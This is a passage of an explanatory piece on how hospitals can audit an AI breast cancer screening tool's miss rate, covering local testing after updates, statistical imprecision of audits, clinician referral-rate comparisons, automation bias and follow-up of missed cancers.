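A hospital also needs to know how often its AI misses disease among its own patients. Hall reports that Clauser recommends regular local testing. Staff would run the software on a representative set of past examinations with known outcomes and repeat the test after every update. They can also collect cancers diagnosed after screening and check what the AI reported at the time. *Monitoring Methodology for an AI Tool for Breast Cancer Screening* likewise argues that hospitals must keep monitoring such software after they start using it.

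Such an audit gives the AI's miss rate but not the excess omission, and the estimate can be imprecise. With 6 cancers per 1,000 women, an audit of 10,000 women would include about 60 cancers. If the AI missed six, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate would run from about 5% to 20%. At an excess omission of 32 points, the break-even gain could then be from 1.7 to 8 percentage points. Cancers that both the radiologist and the AI missed may also take years to appear, so an early audit will underestimate the AI's miss rate.

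Audits of individual clinicians take even longer. *Ensuring radiology reporting quality across a national lung cancer screening program* notes that only 1% to 1.5% of lung screening scans show cancer, so a hospital needs several years of data to judge one reader's detection rate. Referrals are much more common, so a hospital can compare each reader's referral rate with the average sooner. But that comparison can't detect automation bias that affects all readers equally, because the bias lowers the average too.

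Reviewing old examinations doesn't delay anyone's care, but it does require resources, mainly staff time and long follow-up. The hospital also needs a plan for what the review may find. If an auditor sees a likely cancer on the recent scan of a woman who received a normal result, the hospital must contact her at once instead of waiting for the audit to end.
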